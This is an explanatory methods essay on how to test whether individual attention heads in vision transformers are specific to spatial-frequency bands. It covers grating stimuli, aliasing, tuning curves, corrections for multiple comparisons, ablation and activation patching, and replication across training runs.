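The simplest stimulus is a picture of smooth stripes, called a grating. Its brightness at the point $(x,y)$ is

$$s(x,y)=m\left[1+c\cos\big(2\pi f(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)+\phi\big)\right]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are fractions of the image width, $m$ is the mean brightness, $c$ the contrast, $f$ the frequency, $\theta$ the orientation and $\phi$ the phase, which sets the position of the crests. The experimenter can change $f$ and leave everything else alone.

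Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, used such a set to study how ViTs respond to orientation. They combined 36 orientations, four phases and five frequencies, which makes 720 images, and kept the frequencies below the limit of the patch grid to avoid aliasing. For a test of frequency, that would leave out everything finer than 7 cycles in ViT-Base, where most of the claims about texture apply. (Their printed formula sets the upper limit from the patch size, which gives 12 cycles for 32-pixel patches, far above that grid's limit of 3.5. They probably meant the number of patches along a side.)

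Finer stripes alias, which is useful here because it separates image frequency from grid frequency. For vertical stripes on a 14 by 14 grid, the grid frequency is the distance from the image frequency to the nearest multiple of 14.

| Image frequency (cycles per image width) | Grid frequency (cycles) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 |
| 28 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 |
| 35 | 7 |

A head that follows grid frequency should respond similarly to the stripes with 2, 12 and 30 cycles. The stripes with 28, 30 and 35 cycles are within a third of an octave of each other, so a head that follows image frequency should respond similarly to those.

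Mohan and colleagues fixed contrast at the maximum, where a head's response might already be as large as it can get, making all frequencies look equally effective. Repeating the frequency test at a few lower contrasts would show whether the head's preference holds. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which measured tuning in networks that model the mouse visual cortex, varied contrast as well as orientation, phase and frequency.

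Stripes contain no objects, so a second set of stimuli should show the same object in every frequency band. The experimenter takes one photograph of a zebra, isolates each octave in turn, and scales the results to the same contrast. The animal's position and outline are then the same in every version. Natural photographs have about equal power in each octave, so the scaling doesn't distort them much.

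### Tuning curves for the output and for attention

A tuning curve plots the head's response against frequency. For token $i$, the head's output is $o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_jW_h$, where $x_j$ are the tokens that enter the head and $W_h$ its combined value and output weights. One reasonable measure of the response is how far the output moves from its value for a plain grey image:

$$r_h(f)=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{\theta,\phi}\sum_i\big\lVert o_i(f,\theta,\phi)-o_i(\text{grey})\big\rVert^2}$$

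Here $N$ is the number of terms in the sum. The formula takes the size of the change at each token before averaging. If it averaged the tokens first, the changes in a channel that is high in bright patches and low in dark ones would cancel out for 2-cycle stripes but not for 28-cycle stripes, which look the same in every patch. This would bias the curve towards fine stripes.

A head whose response peaks at 28 cycles may not be specific to that frequency. The tokens may already respond most strongly to 28 cycles when they enter the layer, and all 12 heads would then show the same peak. A fairer test compares the share of each head's total response that falls in the octave being tested with the same share for the other 11 heads.

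Attention needs a separate curve, measured with different stimuli. In a picture filled with 28-cycle stripes, all patches are identical, so attention can vary only with position. The experimenter can instead put 14-cycle stripes in the left half and 28-cycle stripes in the right half. Each patch then contains exactly one cycle on the left or two on the right, and the halves differ only in image frequency. Showing each picture again with the halves swapped cancels any preference for one side. A head that selects fine detail gives most of its weight to the 28-cycle half for every query patch. A head that matches frequencies, as the one found with AttentionViz may do, gives most of its weight to the half containing the query patch.

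If the two curves disagree, the experimenter can test where the output's tuning comes from by fixing the attention weights at their values for the grey image and measuring the output again. If the output curve stays the same, the tuning comes from the value and output weights.

### 144 heads and a 5 percent threshold

Testing all the heads of a ViT-Base for a preference, with the usual 5 percent threshold, produces false positives even if no head has one. The expected number is

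$$144\times0.05=7.2$$

for each band. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{144}$, or 99.9 percent, and a count of 12 "specialised" heads would not be surprising. Six bands bring the expected total to 43.

Picking heads by eye makes this worse because nobody counts the comparisons. Someone who looks through 144 heat maps for each of a few photographs and keeps the clearest has run hundreds of informal tests. *When Geometry Aligns* (2026), for example, displays head 0 of a chosen layer because its maps looked compact and easy to interpret. That is a fair way to choose an illustration, but a head chosen this way can't be taken as representative of the other 143.

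Neuroscience has had the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a well-known demonstration in which a brain-imaging analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found "activity" in a dead salmon. It argues that work on neural networks now produces similar false positives, and that correcting for multiple comparisons won't be enough to prevent them.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads it becomes 0.00035, and for 144 heads and six bands 0.00006. This protects against even one false positive but misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass, here to 5 percent. The experimenter sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

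$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{0.05\,k}{144}$$

The first $k$ heads pass. For ten heads to pass, the tenth smallest $p$-value must be at most 0.0035.

The basic correction assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, but heads in one network share their inputs, so this may not hold. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) states this assumption. There, the correction alone retained a majority of heads, while requiring a minimum effect size retained only a small minority. The same could easily happen with frequency. Almost any head's output changes at least slightly with the frequency of the stripes, so with enough images, nearly every head will test as "tuned". A useful criterion therefore also sets a minimum effect, such as twice the average share of response in the named band.

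Experimenters often get their $p$-values by shuffling. They shuffle the labels of the stimuli $B$ times, recompute the score $T$ each time, and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a score of at least }T}{B+1}$$

The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, so passing the Bonferroni threshold for 144 heads takes at least 2,879 shuffles.

The shuffled data must go through the same selection as the real data. For each unit, Mohan and colleagues chose the frequency at which orientation tuning was strongest, and they repeated this selection in every shuffle. Otherwise the real score would have tended to be higher even for an untuned unit, because it would have been the highest of five while each shuffled score came from only one frequency. A frequency test that picks each head's best orientation likewise needs to repeat that selection in every shuffle.

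### Confirming the head on new photographs

As a second protection, the experimenter can choose heads on one half of the images and test only those heads, once, on the held-out half. If about seven heads passed the first test by luck, each has a 5 percent chance of passing again, so on average 0.36 of them pass both tests.

*CogEEGAgent* (2026) measured the benefit of testing on held-out data in simulations with brain-wave recordings. Choosing the best result from a small set of candidates without correction raised the false-positive rate to 16.5 percent, and confirming the result on held-out trials lowered it to 4.9 percent. A shuffling method that compares the best real result with the best result of each shuffle detected more real effects, but it only works if researchers can reproduce their whole search. Researchers who found a head by browsing heat maps usually can't do that, so they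 are better off using held-out images.

To test whether a head is specific to a frequency band, the experimenter should use held-out natural photographs, remove one octave of spatial frequency at a time, and measure how much the head's output changes. The output should change most when the removed octave is the one it is claimed to respond to, including in photographs where fine detail and the main object are in different places.

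Repeating the test on new images doesn't remove a systematic error. If a head responds to contrast rather than to a frequency band, it will do so in every photograph. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), the rankings of 144 heads by effect were almost identical in the discovery and held-out sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The ranking was therefore reliable, but it didn't show what the top heads did.

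### Removing the head and measuring the loss for each band

The experimenter then removes the head and checks whether the model makes less use of the band. A drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs can't show this, because a generally useful head would cause one too. What matters is how the benefit of having the band changes. Let $L(x)$ be the model's loss (its error score) on photograph $x$ and $L(x_{-b})$ its loss after a filter has removed band $b$. With $L_{-h}$ for the loss of the model without head $h$, the effect is

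$$\Delta_{h,b}=\big[L(x_{-b})-L(x)\big]-\big[L_{-h}(x_{-b})-L_{-h}(x)\big]$$

The following numbers are invented.

| Model | Loss on the full photograph | Loss without the band | Benefit of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Without head A | 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| Without head B | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.30 |

Both heads matter equally on full photographs. Removing head A greatly reduces how much the model benefits from the band, so $\Delta$ is 0.12, while removing head B leaves that benefit unchanged, so $\Delta$ is 0. The experimenter repeats the test for every band, because head A would not be specific to one band if its $\Delta$ were similar in all of them. Both halves of the comparison use filtered images, so some of the harm from the images' unfamiliarity cancels.

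### Comparing with random heads

Removing any head from an early layer can disturb everything that follows, so the named head has to be compared with others from the same layer. In ViT-Base, each head has only 11 others to compare with, so even the largest effect gives a $p$-value of 1/12, or 0.083, which isn't significant on its own. Sets of heads allow finer comparisons, because a set with two heads in each of three layers can be compared with more than 280,000 sets of the same layout.

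The number of random sets matters for the same reason as the number of shuffles. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) notes that with 20 random sets the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.048, which is too large to be significant after correcting for 12 comparisons. At least 239 sets would be needed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that one random set was representative in one language model, while in another the results depended mostly on which heads were drawn. It recommends at least five draws when the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction.

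Random heads can also differ from the chosen head in irrelevant ways, such as producing much smaller outputs. *ObserverBench* (2026) matched each chosen head with a control from the same layer that had a similar output size but did not show the same attention pattern. The procedure, fixed in advance, was to rank 784 heads by attention, ablate the top 32 on one set of prompts, select eight, and test those on 256 new prompts. The eight heads had a much larger effect than their controls.

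Removing heads can have a large effect on a task without that effect being specific to the task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removing five selected heads raised the loss on a copying task by 0.412, more than removing any of 1,000 random sets did. The harm to copying exceeded the harm to an arithmetic task by 0.139, but this was within the range of −0.130 to 0.163 that contained 90 percent of the random sets. The heads clearly mattered, but the paper calls their specificity only suggestive.

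### A model for the design: heads that follow contours

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) carried out most of these steps for another visual property. They looked for heads that respond to Gestalt continuity, the principle that people see elements along a smooth curve as belonging together. They tested seven ViTs with 144 heads each, including versions of DINO, CLIP and a masked autoencoder.

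Their main stimuli were coloured blobs on a plain background. They took one patch on the blob's outline and moved it step by step out of line with its neighbours. At each displacement $t$, they measured the largest attention weight that the neighbouring outline patches gave to it. As a control, they rotated the patch by 90 or 270 degrees, which breaks the curve but keeps the pixels. The head's score is the ratio of the two weights, with a minimum of 1:

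$$S_h(t)=\max\!\left(1,\;\frac{a_h^{\text{aligned}}(t)}{a_h^{\text{rotated}}(t)}\right)$$

A score of 8 at $t=0$ means the head attends eight times as much to a patch that completes the curve. The scores of the best heads, plotted against $t$, formed a bell-shaped tuning curve that peaked where the outline was unbroken.

Most of the high-scoring heads were in the first four layers. Tartaglini and Lepori rescored all heads on open curves and on objects from ImageNet, and the scores from different image sets had an average correlation of 0.66. In untrained networks, every head scored 1 except in the first layer, so training produced nearly all of the effect.

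To find out what the heads contribute, they trained a probe to decide from two patch tokens whether the patches belonged to the same blob or to two identical ones. The probe's best accuracy in each model was 90 to 99 percent for intact blobs and 81 to 87 percent when they had scrambled the patches. For each layer they probed, they replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads across all earlier layers with averages. They defined selectivity as the loss of accuracy on intact blobs minus the loss on scrambled ones, and compared it with the selectivity of 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

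Removing the continuity heads was usually more selective than removing random heads in at least one layer of each model. Tartaglini and Lepori call the result "positive, but somewhat preliminary", because many models have more than five possible continuity heads. Some random sets probably included a few of them, which would hide part of the difference.

The test can also make a set of heads look special when it is not. Their charts compare the heads with the middle half of the results from random sets, and a set with no special role has a 25 percent chance of scoring above that range. If 12 layers were independent, the chance of this happening in at least one of them would be 97 percent. The real chance is lower because neighbouring layers share most of the removed heads, but scoring above the range in a model's best layer is still weak evidence. Choosing the layer on one set of images and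 testing it on another would fix this.

None of this is evidence about frequency, because rotating a patch by 90 degrees changes the direction of its waves but not their frequency. A head that responded only to how finely textured a patch is would therefore score 1. The design can be adapted to test frequency by replacing the moving patch with stripes of increasing frequency, and the rotated patch with stripes of equal contrast whose frequency is outside the band.

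### What removing a head can miss or exaggerate

Removing a head means replacing its output, and the replacement can itself cause damage. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the two common choices. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Suppose a head writes values between 4.9 and 5.1 to a channel, with a mean of 5, and later layers have adapted to this. The head passes on almost no information, but zero ablation shifts the channel by about 5, far outside the range those layers normally receive. Mean ablation shifts it by at most 0.1.

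Redundancy has the opposite effect and makes a head look unimportant. If two heads supply the same fine detail and one copy is enough, removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both has a large one. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that removing all the attention in one layer of a ViT-B lowers performance by only about 10 percent. It also reports that contributions to the predicted class were hardly more concentrated in particular heads than in random groups of channels. The study didn't test frequency, but its results raise the possibility that a band-specific function is spread over several heads.

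A null result is hard to interpret. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined a ViT with one head that attended strongly to text in the corner of chest X-rays in 62 percent of 200 images. Painting over the text with realistic tissue shifted attention towards the lungs. But removing the head from a diagnostic model changed 4.9 percent of predictions for the affected images and 5.2 percent for the others. Removing two more heads as well changed 9.8 and 11.7 percent.

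Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other components encode the same text, but their results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the classifier doesn't use the text. They chose the two further heads because their attention was concentrated, not because it fell on the corner text, so removing them is a weak test of redundancy. To establish redundancy, they would have to find a larger set of heads whose removal does have the specific effect.

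One way to look for such sets is to remove many heads at a time. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that removing single heads had no significant effect for most samples. Its main method removes 75 percent of the heads at once, which reduces compensation by the remaining heads.

When a head is removed, later layers can also compensate by changing their output, even if they didn't do the head's job before. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Ablation measures the loss that remains after this compensation, which can be much less than the head normally contributes.

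### Copying a head's output between two versions of a photograph

*Activation patching* avoids some of these problems because its replacement values come from a real image. As Joseph and colleagues describe it, the method changes activity between a pair of contrasting inputs to find the components that matter. For a frequency band, the pair consists of a photograph $x$ and the same photograph without the band, $x_{-b}$, so the object stays the same. The experimenter runs the model on both, copies the head's output from the full photograph into the run on the filtered one, and calculates the share of the lost performance that comes back:

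$$R_{h,b}=\frac{L(x_{-b})-L(x_{-b}\text{ with the output of }h\text{ from }x)}{L(x_{-b})-L(x)}$$

A value of 0 means the head restores nothing, and a value of 1 means it restores everything. A band-specific head should have a high value for its own band and low values for the others.

Copying the head's output in the other direction, from the filtered run into the full one, tests whether the model depends on that head for information from the band. Copying in both directions can reveal redundancy. If either of two heads is enough, replacing one in the full run leaves the model's output unchanged, but restoring one in the filtered run fully recovers that output. The experimenter can also copy only the attention weights or only the values, to see whether the band affects which patches the head attends to or what information it passes on.

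A head might respond to the faint ripples that a filter with a sharp cut-off leaves around edges, so a gradual cut-off is safer. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had a similar problem. When they covered the corner text with a grey square, the head attended to the corner even more, apparently because of the square's contrast.

Patching measures the head's total effect, including whatever later layers do with its output. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, isolate the direct effect with a method called the Diffusion Steering Lens. They run a large CLIP model on a photograph and on random noise, and change the head's output from its value for noise, $z^*$, towards its value for the photograph, $z$:

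$$z_{\text{new}}=z^*+\alpha\,(z-z^*)$$

They then hold the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values for noise, so the change can reach the final vector only through the residual connection. An image generator turns that vector into a picture that is supposed to show what the head contributed.

Takatsuki and colleagues pasted an object, such as a flower, over photographs, then removed the heads whose pictures showed the object. This moved the model's output back towards its output for the original photograph, and did so more than removing random heads from the same layers (50 random draws). Removing some heads with convincing pictures had little effect, and they attribute this to self-repair.

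The generated pictures would be poor evidence about frequency because the image generator adds its own fine texture, and Takatsuki and colleagues warn that it can introduce artefacts. They also set $\alpha$ to 100, which pushes the head's output far beyond its normal range. A frequency test could still freeze later components, but use the filtered photograph instead of noise, set $\alpha$ to 1, and measure the change in the final vector directly. A small direct effect wouldn't refute the claim, because an early head may pass fine detail to a later head that the model depends on.

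### Other training runs and other models

A head that prefers one octave might be an accident of the random weights from which a single training run started. An experimenter comparing several runs should match heads by their tuning curves rather than their numbers, because swapping two heads in a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared training runs of language models that differed only in their random seed. Heads that attend to the previous word appeared at similar times in training but in different places in the network. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns that work on single heads often doesn't establish whether they are representative. A realistic claim about vision transformers would therefore be that training tends to produce a head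 specific to a given frequency band, perhaps within a range of layers.

The experimenter should correct for multiple tests within each run. Without this correction, at a 5 percent threshold, almost every run will contain some head that passes for a given band by chance, so finding one in all five runs would not be evidence of specificity. The experimenter should then repeat the test on models with other patch sizes and training objectives. Mohan and colleagues found that the training objective had the strongest influence on how ViTs encode orientation, and the same may be true of frequency.

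### The closest existing studies

A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no study that had run this whole test for frequency bands, though several had done parts of it. Whole-model tests with filtered images, such as those by Ghiasi and colleagues, measure how much a model relies on a band but don't examine heads.

| Study | Property | What it examined | Tuning curve | Intervention inside the model |
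|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Image frequency and angle | Single heads | No | None |
| Tartaglini and Lepori | Continuity of contours | Single heads | Yes, for attention | Mean ablation of five heads |
| Mohan and colleagues | Orientation | Channels and learned features | Yes | None for single units |
| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Grid frequency | Groups of layers in a language model | No | Low-pass filter on visual tokens |

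Mohan and colleagues list spatial frequency as a topic for future work. Prisma, a toolkit by Joseph and colleagues, provides most of the software for the experiment. It can record activity and ablate components in more than 75 vision and video transformers.
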